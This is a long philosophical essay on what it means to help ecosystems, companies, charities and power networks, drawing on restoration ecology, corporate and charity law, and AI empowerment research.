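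Researchers can test whether a treatment caused a recovery by measuring treated and untreated sites before and after the work. Suppose that native plants cover 30 per cent of both sites at first, and five years later they cover 60 per cent of the treated site and 45 per cent of the untreated one. If the sites are otherwise alike, the treatment accounts for about 15 of the 30 points gained at the treated site, and good weather or natural regrowth accounts for the rest. Researchers who measured only the treated site would wrongly attribute all 30 points to the treatment.

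Researchers who pool many restoration projects often divide each restored site's value by the value for its reference and take the natural logarithm. A site with 30 native species, against 40 in its reference, has a ratio of 0.75 and a logarithm of about −0.29, while a site that matched its reference would have a logarithm of zero. A negative number seems obviously bad for native species but would usually be good for phosphorus in a lake, so the researchers have to reverse the sign for phosphorus before they average the two, based on a judgment they have already made about what a good lake is like.

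The comparison can also mislead if the reference site has itself lost species. Suppose it had 60 species a century ago and has since lost 20 that nobody remembers. A restored site with 30 species would seem to have recovered three quarters of the original number, when it has recovered only half. Ecologists call this problem shifting baselines, because each generation takes the nature it grew up with as normal.

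Even a perfect study of this kind would show only that the work made a site more like its reference. An angling club whose reference was a murky lake full of bream could use the same experiment to test whether stocking clear lakes with bream makes them murky. Neither study would show whether the work had done the lakes any good.

### Climate change and the aims of restoration

For a long time restorers could avoid this question, because returning an ecosystem to its earlier condition served several aims at once. Katie McShane gives an example from the eastern plains of Colorado, where restorers often try to turn farmland and ranchland back into the shortgrass prairie that covered the area before farming, ranching and housing development. Restoring the prairie was faithful to the land's history, gave native species somewhere to live, and was likely to produce an ecosystem that did well, since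 prairie had done well there before.

As the climate changes, restorers with these different aims can disagree about what to plant even if they agree about the climate forecasts. Suppose the plains become too hot and dry for some of the old grasses. A restorer who cares most about history would keep sowing the old mixture, even if much of it died. One who cares most about the species would collect the struggling grasses and plant them somewhere cooler. A third, who wants the land to support a thriving grassland, might sow grasses from farther south that have never grown in Colorado.

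Assisted colonisation means moving a species to a place where it is more likely to survive. A species that can't survive where it is and can't move by itself may die out unless someone moves it. Conservationists used to assume that the best way to save a species was to protect its native habitat, which usually helped the habitat as well. But as McShane points out, a species that is moved may significantly change the ecosystem that receives it. Someone has to judge whether that change is for the better, and the survival of the species isn't enough to decide this.

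The Society for Ecological Restoration deals with the problem partly through how it defines the reference ecosystem. Its standards treat climate change as part of the background to which species will have to adapt, but count ploughing and overgrazing as degradation. The reference for a prairie therefore excludes ploughing but includes warmer summers, although people caused both. This is sensible in practice, because restorers can stop the ploughing on a site but cannot cool its climate. However, the distinction reflects what restorers can undo rather than how much the prairie has changed, since one that dies of heat has changed at least as much as one that a farmer ploughed up.

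### Is "health" a scientific term?

Ecologists often describe what they are restoring as the health of an ecosystem. Karr used "health" and "biotic integrity" for the same thing, and believed that careful monitoring of fish could assess it quickly. A defender of the term can point out that trained biologists will mostly agree about Jordan Creek and Station 6, and that sensitive species disappearing, omnivores taking over and predators declining tend to occur together as streams deteriorate. A doctor who found symptoms that regularly occurred together would feel entitled to call them a disease.

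Newman, the critic of intrinsic value, would accept the measurements but deny that they show anything has been harmed. The comparison with medicine supports him, because a patient's symptoms matter to the patient, while a stream has no preferences about its condition. Karr's index counts tumours and damaged fins, which are real signs of illness, but in the fish rather than the stream. The index also lowers a stream's score for parasites, although they belong to its community as much as the fish do.

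Karr could answer that by a healthy stream he only meant one that can go on serving people. Newman's paper suggests why conservationists may find this answer uncomfortable. If usefulness is what matters, each case has to be judged on evidence about usefulness, and a dam that provides electricity and flood control may serve people better than the river did. The dam's owners could agree with every measurement in Karr's index and still build it. Conservationists who object that the river would be less healthy need "less healthy" to mean something other than "less useful".

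"Ecosystem health" combines a measurement with a value judgment. Once people have agreed on a reference condition, scientists can measure how far a stream departs from it and correct one another's mistakes. Calling the stream unhealthy also implies that the departure is bad, which scientists can't establish by counting fish.

### Tomasik's reversal

Karr, the Society and the IUCN all assume that an ecosystem is better off when it survives and keeps working. Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, questions this assumption in *Suffering-Focused Ecocentrism* (2016). He asks why the philosopher Lawrence Johnson identified an ecosystem's interests with continuing to function rather than with avoiding harm. If people who think preventing suffering matters more than promoting happiness extended this view to ecosystems, they might conclude that it would be best to have fewer ecosystems.

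He then tries several ways of inferring an ecosystem's interests from its behaviour. When people break up a habitat, large predators become rarer. Ecologists call this damage, but we usually take an animal's response to new circumstances as a sign of its preferences, so perhaps the ecosystem prefers fewer predators. An animal that tries a food and comes back for more presumably likes it. In parts of California's coastal scrub, frequent fires let in weeds that burn more easily, which leads to more fires, so perhaps the scrub likewise likes burning. And since ecosystems never stop changing, perhaps they are never content.

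Tomasik doesn't think these readings are correct. He thinks attributing desires to ecosystems is strained, and he gives ecosystems little moral weight compared with animals. Someone could also object that repeatedly returning to something is poor evidence that it is good even for a person, since people keep scratching insect bites. That objection applies equally to inferring from a forest's regrowth after a storm that regrowth is good for it. With an animal, we can test a reading against other evidence, such as its cries, its injuries and what it does when it is free to leave. We have no comparable evidence for an ecosystem, so it is hard to see what could show that the usual reading is right and the reversed one wrong.

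A person who accepted the reversed reading could keep using Karr's index without changing any measurement or grade. They would prefer low scores and regard Jordan Creek, with eighteen species and a score of 58, as the stream in the worst condition.

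## What does it mean to help an organisation or a power network?

People set up charities and build power networks to get something done. A helper can read the charity's founding document, or ask the engineers what the network has to supply and to whom. A conferred purpose is one that people give a system by design, charter or use. It provides a standard of good that the residents' lake lacked, because nobody made the lake for a reason.

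The people who give a system its purpose may disagree about it, change their minds or get what they wanted. Some organisations also make decisions of their own that may depart from what their founders intended. Helping such an organisation might mean serving it as a principal, much as one would serve a person.

### When can a group be a principal?

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit set out what group agency requires in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. An agent has belief-like states, which represent how things are, and goal-like states, which specify how things should be. It can use both to act when the world doesn't match its goals. These conditions are the same for a person, a robot and a committee. A group meets them if its members have a way of forming joint beliefs and goals and acting on them fairly consistently.

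A company with a board usually qualifies. The board reads the accounts, adopts a plan, tells managers to carry it out, and changes the plan if sales fall short. A charity with active trustees works much the same, though its founding document limits the goals they can adopt.

A market doesn't seem to be a group agent. The price of wheat falls after a good harvest, but the market isn't trying to reach any particular price. Farmers and bakers each respond for their own reasons, and the price is a by-product. A language is even further from being an agent. French is not a group agent, though the Académie française probably is, because it can adopt a position on an English loanword and campaign against it.

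A group's views can also differ from those of its members. Suppose a charity's three trustees agree that it should open a shelter if the town needs one and the charity can afford it, and not otherwise. Ann thinks both are true. Bilal thinks the town needs a shelter but the charity can't afford it, and Carla thinks the charity can afford it but the town doesn't need it. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but Bilal and Carla both oppose the shelter. If the trustees vote only on whether to open it, they will reject it, which contradicts the majority views on need and cost. If they vote on need and cost separately and accept what follows, the charity will open a shelter that most of them consider a mistake.

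List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers if it gives members equal weight, treats every question alike and settles every question. A board that wants to be consistent may therefore have to adopt a view that most of its members reject. If this charity's rules say that the trustees' votes on the reasons decide the matter, an assistant working for it should help open the shelter. If the assistant instead polled the trustees about the shelter and followed the majority, it would be serving two of them against the charity.

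Some AI researchers accept a looser test, which is whether it is useful to describe a thing as having aims. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply it to businesses, universities and governments, and accept that the same thing may be an agent in one context and not in another. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, also asks whether it makes sense to model a collective as an agent, but admits he has no satisfactory answer to what makes it one. His dialogue treats a corporation as clearly an agent and a random crowd as clearly not one, and mentions an ecosystem and a computer network as possible edge cases without settling either.

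The looser test suits someone who wants to predict what a group will do. A trader may predict prices well by saying that the market "wants" lower interest rates, but that doesn't let anyone take instructions from the market. List and Pettit's conditions are more useful to a helper because a group that meets them usually has a procedure for making decisions. A company can act through its board to appoint a helper and later tell that helper to stop, so it can be a principal in nearly the ordinary legal sense.

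When a system doesn't meet the conditions, a helper can only go by the purposes that people give it. The Welsh Government wants a million people to speak Welsh by 2050, and someone who teaches Welsh to adults clearly serves that aim. A purist might care more about keeping out English words, even if stricter rules discouraged learners. We can say which policy serves which aim, but Welsh has no board to choose between the aims.

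### The interests of the company

An organisation's board can be wrong about what is good for the organisation, or can put its own interests first. The lawyer Christopher Stone thought it was easier to tell when a lawn needs water than what a large institution wants. Courts still have to decide what is good for a company, because its directors must act in its interests and can be liable if they don't.

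Section 172 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to do what they honestly believe is most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of all its members, who in an ordinary company are the shareholders. Directors must also consider the long-term consequences of a decision, the company's employees, its relationships with suppliers and customers, the community and environment, its reputation, and fairness between members. If the company has another purpose, as a charitable company does, directors must aim to achieve that purpose instead of benefiting the members.

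The government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* warn directors against paying lip service to the matters the Act lists for them to consider. But the notes also leave it to the directors' good faith to decide what counts as success, so that courts don't end up running businesses. If the directors sincerely think that success means steady growth, a judge will not overrule them in favour of higher dividends. The same applies to a charitable company's purposes. An assistant trying to work out what is good for a company would therefore find in the Act mostly a rule about who decides.

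Canadian law distinguishes a company's interests more sharply from those of its shareholders. In 2007, investors led by the Ontario teachers' pension fund agreed to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, for about 52 billion Canadian dollars. Bell Canada would guarantee about 30 billion dollars of the debt used to fund the purchase. Shareholders were to receive about 40 per cent more than the earlier market price, and almost 98 per cent of the votes cast favoured the deal. But Bell Canada's existing bonds lost about 20 per cent of their value. Bondholders sued, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court of Canada as BCE v 1976 Debentureholders (2008).

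The court ruled for BCE, noting that the bondholders could have negotiated for protection against such a takeover when they lent the money but had not. It also held that directors owe their duty of loyalty to the corporation alone, and must put its interests first when they conflict with those of shareholders or anyone else. To work out those interests, directors may consider shareholders, employees, creditors, consumers, governments and the environment. Judges will accept the directors' decision if it falls within a range of reasonable alternatives.

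An appeal court in Quebec had earlier sided with the bondholders, and a comment from the University of Toronto Faculty of Law argued that a duty owed to everyone is in effect owed to no one. The Supreme Court partly answered this objection by holding that directors owe loyalty only to the corporation. But directors still have to decide what is best for the corporation when a deal benefits its shareholders and harms its lenders, and the Court mostly left that decision to them. The sale, which nearly everyone who voted had supported, collapsed at the end of 2008 after the accountants KPMG doubted that BCE would still be solvent once it had taken on the debt.

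### How insolvency changes the answer

Directors of a failing company have to consider its creditors, even if they hardly did so while it was healthy. Suppose a company has assets worth £8 million and owes £10 million. If it closes now, its creditors share £8 million and its shareholders get nothing. The directors could instead try a venture with a one in four chance of raising the assets to £16 million and a three in four chance of reducing them to £2 million.

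The venture lowers the expected value of the company's assets from £8 million to £5.5 million. Yet the shareholders should want it, because they have nothing left to lose and would have a one-in-four chance of keeping £6 million after the company pays its debts, worth £1.5 million on average. The creditors' expected share falls from £8 million to £4 million. The venture is also the company's only chance of survival. A helper who judged the company's good by its shareholders' returns or by its continued existence would therefore recommend the gamble.

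The UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022) explains why directors generally shouldn't take such a gamble. In May 2009, a company called AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was then solvent but faced pollution claims of uncertain size, and almost ten years later it went into insolvent administration. BTI, which had taken over AWA's legal claims, argued that AWA's directors should have considered its creditors before paying the dividend.

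The judges unanimously rejected this claim because AWA had faced only a real risk of insolvency, which was neither imminent nor probable. But they confirmed that a company's interests include those of its creditors as a whole when it is insolvent or close to it, or when insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. From then on, directors must balance the interests of creditors against those of shareholders, giving creditors more weight as the company's difficulties grow. Once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, the creditors' interests become paramount because the shareholders no longer have anything of value in the company.

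According to the UK Supreme Court, directors still owe this duty to the company, not to its creditors. The company remains the beneficiary throughout, but what counts as its interests depends on who stands to gain or lose from what the directors do with its assets. This is a sensible way to stop directors gambling with other people's money, but it makes the company look less like something with a good of its own and more like a way of protecting several groups of people. If the company itself had something to lose, one might expect the law to protect it most as it neared its end. Instead, the law lets it end and protects the people it owes.

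### Does a group have a well-being of its own?

Judges don't have to decide whether anything is ever good for a company itself, but philosophers have recently begun to discuss the question. Eric Wiland's *What Is Group Well-Being?* (2022) describes four views of how a group's well-being relates to its members'. Eliminativists say that groups have no well-being. This is plausible for people waiting outside a shop, who may each be worse off for being cold without the crowd being worse off as well. Reductivists think a group's well-being is determined entirely by its members'. Others think the two are independent, so a factory that makes a lot of widgets is doing well however its workers feel. Partialists think a group's well-being depends on both its members' well-being and its own success, so a firm with miserable staff and a very successful mission might be as well off as a happier firm that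 achieves less.

Reductivists still have to choose a formula. If they add up everyone's well-being, a large enough group of people whose lives are barely worth living counts as better off than a billion people with excellent lives. If they take the average, one very fortunate person can outweigh everyone else. Suppose that in one group a hundred people each score 5, while in another 99 people score 1 and one person scores 500. The second group has the higher average, 5.99, although all but one of its members are worse off than anyone in the first. An assistant that used averages could also make a company "better off" by dismissing its unhappiest employees, without improving anybody's life.

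Wayne Sumner holds that collectives have no interests beyond those of their members. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, accept that we can owe it to an organisation to keep a promise or show gratitude. But they argue that organisations have no welfare because they aren't conscious, which is much the same reason sentientists give for denying that rivers have welfare.

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, defends the opposite view. Many philosophers think people do well when their desires are satisfied, or when they achieve something worthwhile. On one popular theory, a desire is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. A charity's aim of reducing poverty seems to play that role, so if getting what one wants is good for a person, it should be good for the charity too. Takahashi also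 imagines a company that raises pay and dividends for no good reason. All its employees and shareholders gain, but people might say the company has suffered because it is losing assets.

The pay rise is a good counterexample to the view that a company's good is the combined good of its members, but it is weaker evidence that the company is a beneficiary. "Bad for the company" may only mean that the company is now less able to do what people want from it, just as rust is bad for a car. Takahashi's argument from desire is stronger, but it relies on theories that philosophers developed for conscious beings, and the critics dispute whether those theories hold when nobody is there to enjoy the success.

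Takahashi suggests weakening the consciousness requirement so that a thing can have well-being only if it is capable of consciousness or has a part with well-being. Companies meet this requirement because they are made up of people. An ecosystem containing animals that can feel might meet it too, which Takahashi accepts, since meeting it doesn't prove that a thing has well-being. To have well-being, the lake would still need something like a desire or an achievement of its own, and unlike a company, it has no board that could give it one.

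Wiland thinks that members' welfare might also depend on how their group is doing, so that people are better off simply because their department or country is thriving. If so, helping a department may benefit its members in a way not reflected in their salaries. Even people who doubt that the department itself has any welfare would then have a reason to care about it.

### A charity that has done its job

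President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It raised money through the March of Dimes, a campaign that asked ordinary Americans for small donations, and spent it on caring for polio patients and on research, including Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine worked. Cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. The foundation was good at raising money and had many volunteers, but its main task was disappearing. In 1958, its leaders changed its focus to birth defects, and it later took the name March of Dimes.

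The change helped the institution if helping means keeping it in existence. It also let staff keep their jobs and volunteers go on working together. Whether it served the foundation's purpose depends on how broadly we describe that purpose. Work on birth defects did little or nothing to defeat polio. Someone who considered only polio might have spent the money on people the disease had already paralysed, or on vaccinating children in other countries. But if the purpose was to protect children from disabling illness, the vaccine had completed one part of the work and the foundation was moving on to another.

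A sincere helper could accept either description. An assistant asked to preserve the foundation would have favoured a new cause, and could easily have found a description of the foundation's purpose to justify that choice, while one asked to defeat polio might have recommended winding the organisation down once the work was done. I doubt studying the foundation more closely would have shown which assistant was helping it.

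Takahashi's account doesn't settle the matter either. If satisfying an organisation's desires is good for it, the vaccine was very good for the foundation. But satisfying one desire gives the foundation no reason to acquire another, and people don't usually think they help someone who has just achieved an ambition by giving them a new one. The best case for the change is probably that the foundation could do a lot of good for children with birth defects. That is a good reason to have kept it going, but the children benefit rather than the foundation.

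### How cy-près redirects charitable money

The foundation's leaders made the change themselves. Trustees can't always do this, because a founder or donor may have tied the money to one purpose. English and American courts can then use a rule called *cy-près*, Norman French for "as near as possible". A court can direct the money to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible or the charity has achieved it as far as it can. In England, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, can also do this. Under the Charities Act 2011, both must consider the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and whether it would be suitable and effective today.

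In Jackson v Phillips (1867), a Massachusetts court applied the rule to a gift whose original purpose had become obsolete. Francis Jackson, who died in 1861, had left money to create public opinion that would end slavery in the United States. By the time the court decided the case, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. Jackson's relatives could have claimed the money if the gift had failed, but the court directed it to the education of formerly enslaved people. Jackson hadn't asked for this, but someone who wanted to end slavery would probably also want the people it had harmed to go to school.

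Under *cy-près*, the purpose matters more than the organisation. A court may transfer the money to another charity and let the original one close. The polio foundation did roughly the opposite when it stayed open and changed its cause. If a court had treated the foundation's funds as strictly tied to polio, it might have given them to a rehabilitation hospital.

Courts have also resisted using *cy-près* merely to put money to better use. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left a fund for charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy part of California, including help for its needy residents. Her oil shares then became worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundation in charge wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, where it could have done more good, but a court refused in 1986. The rule is frustrating for anyone who wants charities to do as much good as possible, but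 it also protects donors from trustees who think they have a better idea. The trustees who wanted an opera house instead of poor relief could not use *cy-près* while their town still had poor people.

### Which customers does the network serve?

A power network has no single founding document, and its users can give it purposes, as well as its designers. The American government built the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, largely so that researchers could share expensive computers, but within a few years they were using it mostly for email. A technician who improved the email service would not have been damaging the network. Engineers designed most local electricity lines to carry power from large power stations to homes, but some households now use them to sell power from their rooftop solar panels. A helper who kept strictly to the original design might treat those sales as a fault.

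Even if we accept, as Basl does, that artefacts have interests, we would need to know whose purpose determines the network's. The answer affects ordinary engineering decisions. Engineers might have to replace a cable in a network with 100,000 customers, for example. Plan A cuts off 10,000 homes, each using 1.5 kilowatts, for one hour. Plan B instead cuts off 500 firms, which together use 60 megawatts, for ten hours.

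Under plan A, 10,000 customers lose 60 minutes each, a total of 600,000 minutes, or an average of 6 minutes for each of the network's 100,000 customers. Under plan B, 500 customers lose 600 minutes each, a total of 300,000 minutes, or an average of 3. Plan B is therefore better by average interruption time. But the homes use 15 megawatts between them, so plan A leaves 15 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, while plan B leaves 600.

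| Measure | Plan A: homes | Plan B: firms | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average interruption per customer on the network | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | B |
| Share of customers who lose power | 10% | 0.5% | B |
| Average interruption for those who lose power | 1 hour | 10 hours | A |
| Energy not supplied | 15 MWh | 600 MWh | A |

These figures are illustrative, but both kinds of measure are in use. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, defines the average interruption per customer and several related measures in its standard 1366. In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem sets local network companies targets for the number and length of interruptions, and rewards or penalises them accordingly. It has also judged the companies that run the high-voltage transmission lines by energy not supplied.

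Averaging over customers gives a flat and a steelworks equal weight, while counting energy gives the steelworks far more because it uses more power. Changing these weights can change which plan is better. If each minute without power counted more than twice as heavily for a firm as for a home, plan A would do better on the customer measure. If a megawatt-hour were worth more than forty times as much to the homes as to the firms, plan B would do better on a measure of the value of lost energy. Economists can help with such comparisons by asking customers what they would pay to avoid a power cut. But poorer households can't offer as much, so someone still has to decide whether willingness to pay is a fair measure of what they lose.

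The standard also lets companies report their ordinary performance separately from days of extreme disruption, such as those after a severe storm. This makes sense for judging routine maintenance, because one hurricane could otherwise hide years of improvement. But it also means that a company can get a good score even if a storm left families without heating for a week. An AI system that ran the network to improve the ordinary score would have little reason to prepare for storms.

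Some interventions improve the network on every measure. Replacing a rotten pole before it falls reduces both the time customers spend without power and the energy that goes undelivered, and neither the homes nor the firms would object. But when plans A and B conflict, the engineers can't choose between them just by aiming to do what is best for the network. They need to know whether their task is to keep as many customers connected as possible or to deliver as much of the energy customers want as they can.

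### Norms for an AI that serves an institution

Institutions already have rules about how people in particular positions should behave when goals conflict. Tan and colleagues' proposal to align AI with negotiated norms suited to its role could use these rules. They think training a machine to maximise a learned reward suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. A regulator might accept such a trade-off for power cuts by setting a value for each megawatt-hour lost. For broader work, Tan and colleagues expect different AI systems to follow different standards, instead of one system trying to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity.

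For an AI that advises a company, directors' duties are a good starting point. A system designed only to maximise shareholders' returns would recommend the desperate venture to the insolvent company with £8 million in assets. A system that followed a director's duties would monitor the company's solvency and give creditors' interests more weight as insolvency approached. Its programmers wouldn't need to know what the company wants, or whether a company can want anything. Likewise, an AI that works for a charity could follow a trustee's duties, keeping to the charity's purposes and asking a court or regulator before departing from them.

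Role norms can also protect people outside the institution. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation system keeps people on a social network but makes them more politically polarised, and its developer carries on regardless. The system helps its operator but harms others. A negotiated norm could forbid this, just as building regulations prevent an architect from designing a cheap but dangerous house for a client.

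The proposal works best where an institution has had time to develop its norms. Company lawyers have argued for decades about what directors owe to creditors, and an AI can use their conclusions without repeating the argument. The proposal is harder to apply to new cases. If the polio foundation had used an AI adviser in 1958, a trustee's norms would have required it to be honest about the choice and to respect the leaders' authority to make it, but wouldn't have determined whether it should recommend working on birth defects or closing.

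To negotiate a new norm for the foundation, somebody would have had to decide who had a stake in it. Donors, volunteers, staff and polio patients clearly did. Children with birth defects had little stake in a polio charity, but they had a great deal to gain if it began to help them. Whether to invite their parents would have depended on the foundation's purpose, which the negotiation was supposed to decide.

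## Can one help without deciding what the system is for?

The polio foundation's leaders had to decide what the foundation was for before they could choose its next project. A donor could have put that question off, because money would have been useful whatever the leaders decided. Perhaps other helpers can avoid the question too, by supplying things that are useful for almost any purpose, expanding what the system can do, or only preventing damage.

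### Supplying useful resources

Shah thought that money and power would probably help a country whatever its goal, because a country knows how to use them. Money is useful for almost any purpose because its owner, including a government, can choose what to buy and save the rest. But a helper who arms a government at war with half its citizens has already decided who counts as the country.

Phosphorus is probably the closest thing to money in a lake, since everything living there depends on it. But nobody in the lake decides how much of it to use, or for what. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, explains that water plants can protect a clear lake from extra nutrients only up to a point. Beyond that point, the lake tends to turn cloudy abruptly, so adding phosphorus that helps the algae can destroy the plants.

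Something similar happens on land. Chen, Blowes and colleagues (2025), in *Local nutrient addition drives plant diversity losses but not biotic homogenization*, report on 72 grasslands on six continents where researchers fertilised small plots every year. After four years, the fertilised plots had fewer plant species than the unfertilised ones, and native species had declined more than non-native ones. To find out why, researchers in a Tibetan meadow shone lamps on the lower plants. *Trait‐Mediated Competition for Light Underpins Plant Diversity Loss Under Eutrophication* concludes that fertilised plots lose species mainly because the lower plants don't get enough light.

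Dams cut the supply of nutrients to Kootenay Lake in British Columbia, and the Province of B.C. reports that the lake's kokanee salmon declined significantly through the 1980s. Since 1992, workers have added liquid fertiliser to the lake every year from spring to early autumn. The Fish & Wildlife Compensation Program (FWCP) helps to pay for this. Its *Nutrient Restoration Program* (2024) gives the aim as rebuilding the food web that existed before the dams. Its *Kootenay Lake Nutrient Restoration* sets a target of 747,000 to 1.2 million spawning kokanee, averaging 23 centimetres long.

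Phosphorus in Lake Constance, on the borders of Germany, Switzerland and Austria, rose from 7 to 87 micrograms per litre between 1951 and 1979. According to *Oligotrophication outweighs effects of global warming* (Stich and Brinker, 2010), the authorities had brought it back to 7.6 by 2007 by treating wastewater. Fishermen now catch small fish, and The Local's *Lake Constance fishers fret* reports that some people have suggested putting phosphate back. That might not be enough to restore the fish, since the Thünen Institute's *Lake Constance whitefish* attributes the collapse of the whitefish population to overfishing as well as environmental changes. Fishermen elsewhere in Switzerland have also complained that their lakes are too clean. An official quoted in Swissinfo's *"Too clean" Swiss lakes threaten fish stocks* replied that "from the ecological point of view" there was no intention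 of going back.

Both programmes bring a lake closer to its condition before people changed it, one by adding phosphorus and the other by removing it. A helper who knew only that phosphorus is useful couldn't have designed either programme.

Supplying resources works well when someone in the system can decide how to use them. A spare transformer in a warehouse is useful to a power network whether its engineers care more about the number of customers connected or the amount of energy delivered, so the helper can let the engineers decide what counts as good. Extra electricity would not be useful, because it would upset the balance between supply and demand. A lake has no one to make such decisions, so a helper who adds something to it sets the standard by choosing how much to add.

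### Increasing what a system can do

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of how much an agent can affect its surroundings. They present it as independent of any particular task, and as suitable for cases as different as money in a bank account and the sugar around a bacterium. The measure is

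E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

s is the present state, A is a sequence of actions over a chosen number of steps, and S′ is the state at the end. H measures uncertainty in bits. The first H is an observer's uncertainty about the end state before learning which actions the agent took, and the second is the uncertainty left after learning them. The difference, I, is the amount of information the actions provide about the end state. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions.

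Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. Her choice determines which room she ends up in, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If somebody locks two of the doors, it falls to 1 bit. If all four are open but two lead to the same room, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a revolving floor throws her into a random room, it is zero, because her choice has no influence over where she ends up.

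Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment instead of working out what the person wants. In their first experiment, four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. For comparison, another assistant tried to infer which square the person wanted to reach. It always succeeded when it chose between two squares and one was the right one, but only 55 per cent of the time when the right square was missing from its list. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant nothing more to learn from. The empowering assistant had no list of goals and succeeded in all 100 trials, though the person took 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6.

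Twenty volunteers then tried to land a spacecraft in a video game with the help of an automatic copilot. They succeeded 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot, and 33 per cent with one whose training also rewarded a rough version of empowerment. The second copilot helped mostly by keeping the craft steady. But both copilots were rewarded for landing in the right place, although neither could see where that was. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. A charity could likewise keep its options open by never spending its money.

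Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code. When the next stretch of a program is easy to predict, typing it reveals little about how the program will turn out. They therefore trained the assistant to write the longest stretch that a language model can readily predict and then stop, leaving the real decisions to the programmer. In tests with a simulated programmer, this nearly tripled the average success rate on difficult problems compared with a conventionally trained assistant.

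In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent said they would rather use the empowering assistant than an untrained one that made suggestions of limited length. The empowering assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and people accepted a larger share of them, 8.1 per cent against 6.2 per cent. The results are encouraging, but the study was small and all its tasks were competition problems, which often differ from everyday programming.

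All of these people had goals, and the researchers judged the help by whether people reached those goals or liked the assistant. Ellis and colleagues chose how predictable a suggestion had to be partly by asking pilot participants which version they preferred, and they describe empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that we can't tell from a loss of empowerment alone what people can still attain "by their own lights". The objection matters even more for a lake, because it has no goals that empowerment could be a proxy for.

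### Whose actions count?

The formula also needs a set of actions and a set of outcomes. A programmer's actions are the keys she can press, and the outcomes are the programs she can write. Someone has to specify both, since an effect that the agent's sensors miss adds nothing to its empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't detect where the box is.

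It is hard to find anything in a lake that could count as its actions. The mud releases phosphorus, but the conditions around it determine how much, so the lake has no alternative actions available. Its empowerment would therefore be zero in every state. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so by their account the lake would always be dead. A helper could instead treat the movements of the fish as the lake's actions, but would then be measuring how much control the fish have.

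Another option is to count what the neighbours do to the lake, such as adding or removing a little phosphorus. When the lake is well inside one of its stable states, it recovers from either change, and their choice makes no difference a few years later. When it is on the threshold between the two states, their choice decides which state it ends up in. A helper who looked several years ahead and maximised the neighbours' influence would therefore try to keep the lake on the threshold, where neither swimmers nor anglers could rely on it. A helper who looked only a few days ahead would have much less reason to do this. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) says more generally that short-term and long-term empowerment usually lead to different actions.

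Empowerment is easier to apply to a power network, because its operators can switch lines and start generators. But being able to black out a city adds to their empowerment just as being able to light it does. If we count the customers' actions instead, there are many agents whose actions interfere with one another, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for a single agent doesn't extend directly to that case.

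In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) had an assistant maximise a simulated user's empowerment on a small grid shared with a bystander. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 layouts each. Depending on the kind, the bystander had less influence than with a randomly acting assistant in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment often helped the bystander but made the user less successful, and Yang and colleagues found "no ground truth" about whom to put first. Engineers choosing between cutting off homes and cutting off firms would face the same problem.

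Empowerment is a promising way to help people whose goals the helper doesn't know, and it might also work for a board of trustees. For a lake or a power network, the helper has to choose whose actions count, which outcomes to distinguish and how far ahead to look. Those choices determine which state ranks best, so they amount to a standard for what is good.

### Only preventing damage

People who disagree about what would be good for a lake can still agree that draining it would be bad. A working system usually has many more ways to break than to improve, so a large random change will probably make it worse by most standards. People with different goals for a system also tend to object to some of the same changes, since swimmers and anglers both need water in the lake. A helper who only avoided what everyone calls damage wouldn't have to choose between those goals.

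But damage is a change for the worse, so a helper has to know what would be worse and what to compare it with. Yang and colleagues describe how AI researchers have dealt with this. Some say a machine harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been if it hadn't acted, which requires a measure of welfare. Others penalise a machine for putting states of the world out of reach. This avoids measuring anyone's welfare, but a helper who applied it to the lake would have to treat losing the turbid state as seriously as losing the clear one.

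Fires and floods can destroy and renew the same place. A fire in a lodgepole pine forest may kill most of the trees, but many of these pines carry cones sealed with resin, which open in the heat and drop their seeds on bare, sunlit ground. The forest is badly damaged compared with the day before, but such fires are normal over several centuries. Someone considering that longer period might say that putting out every fire damages the forest, because other trees may gradually replace the pines. Spring floods also naturally carry nutrients into Kootenay Lake, and the fertiliser programme imitates them. A dam that holds back a flood can protect houses downstream but deprive a lake of nutrients.

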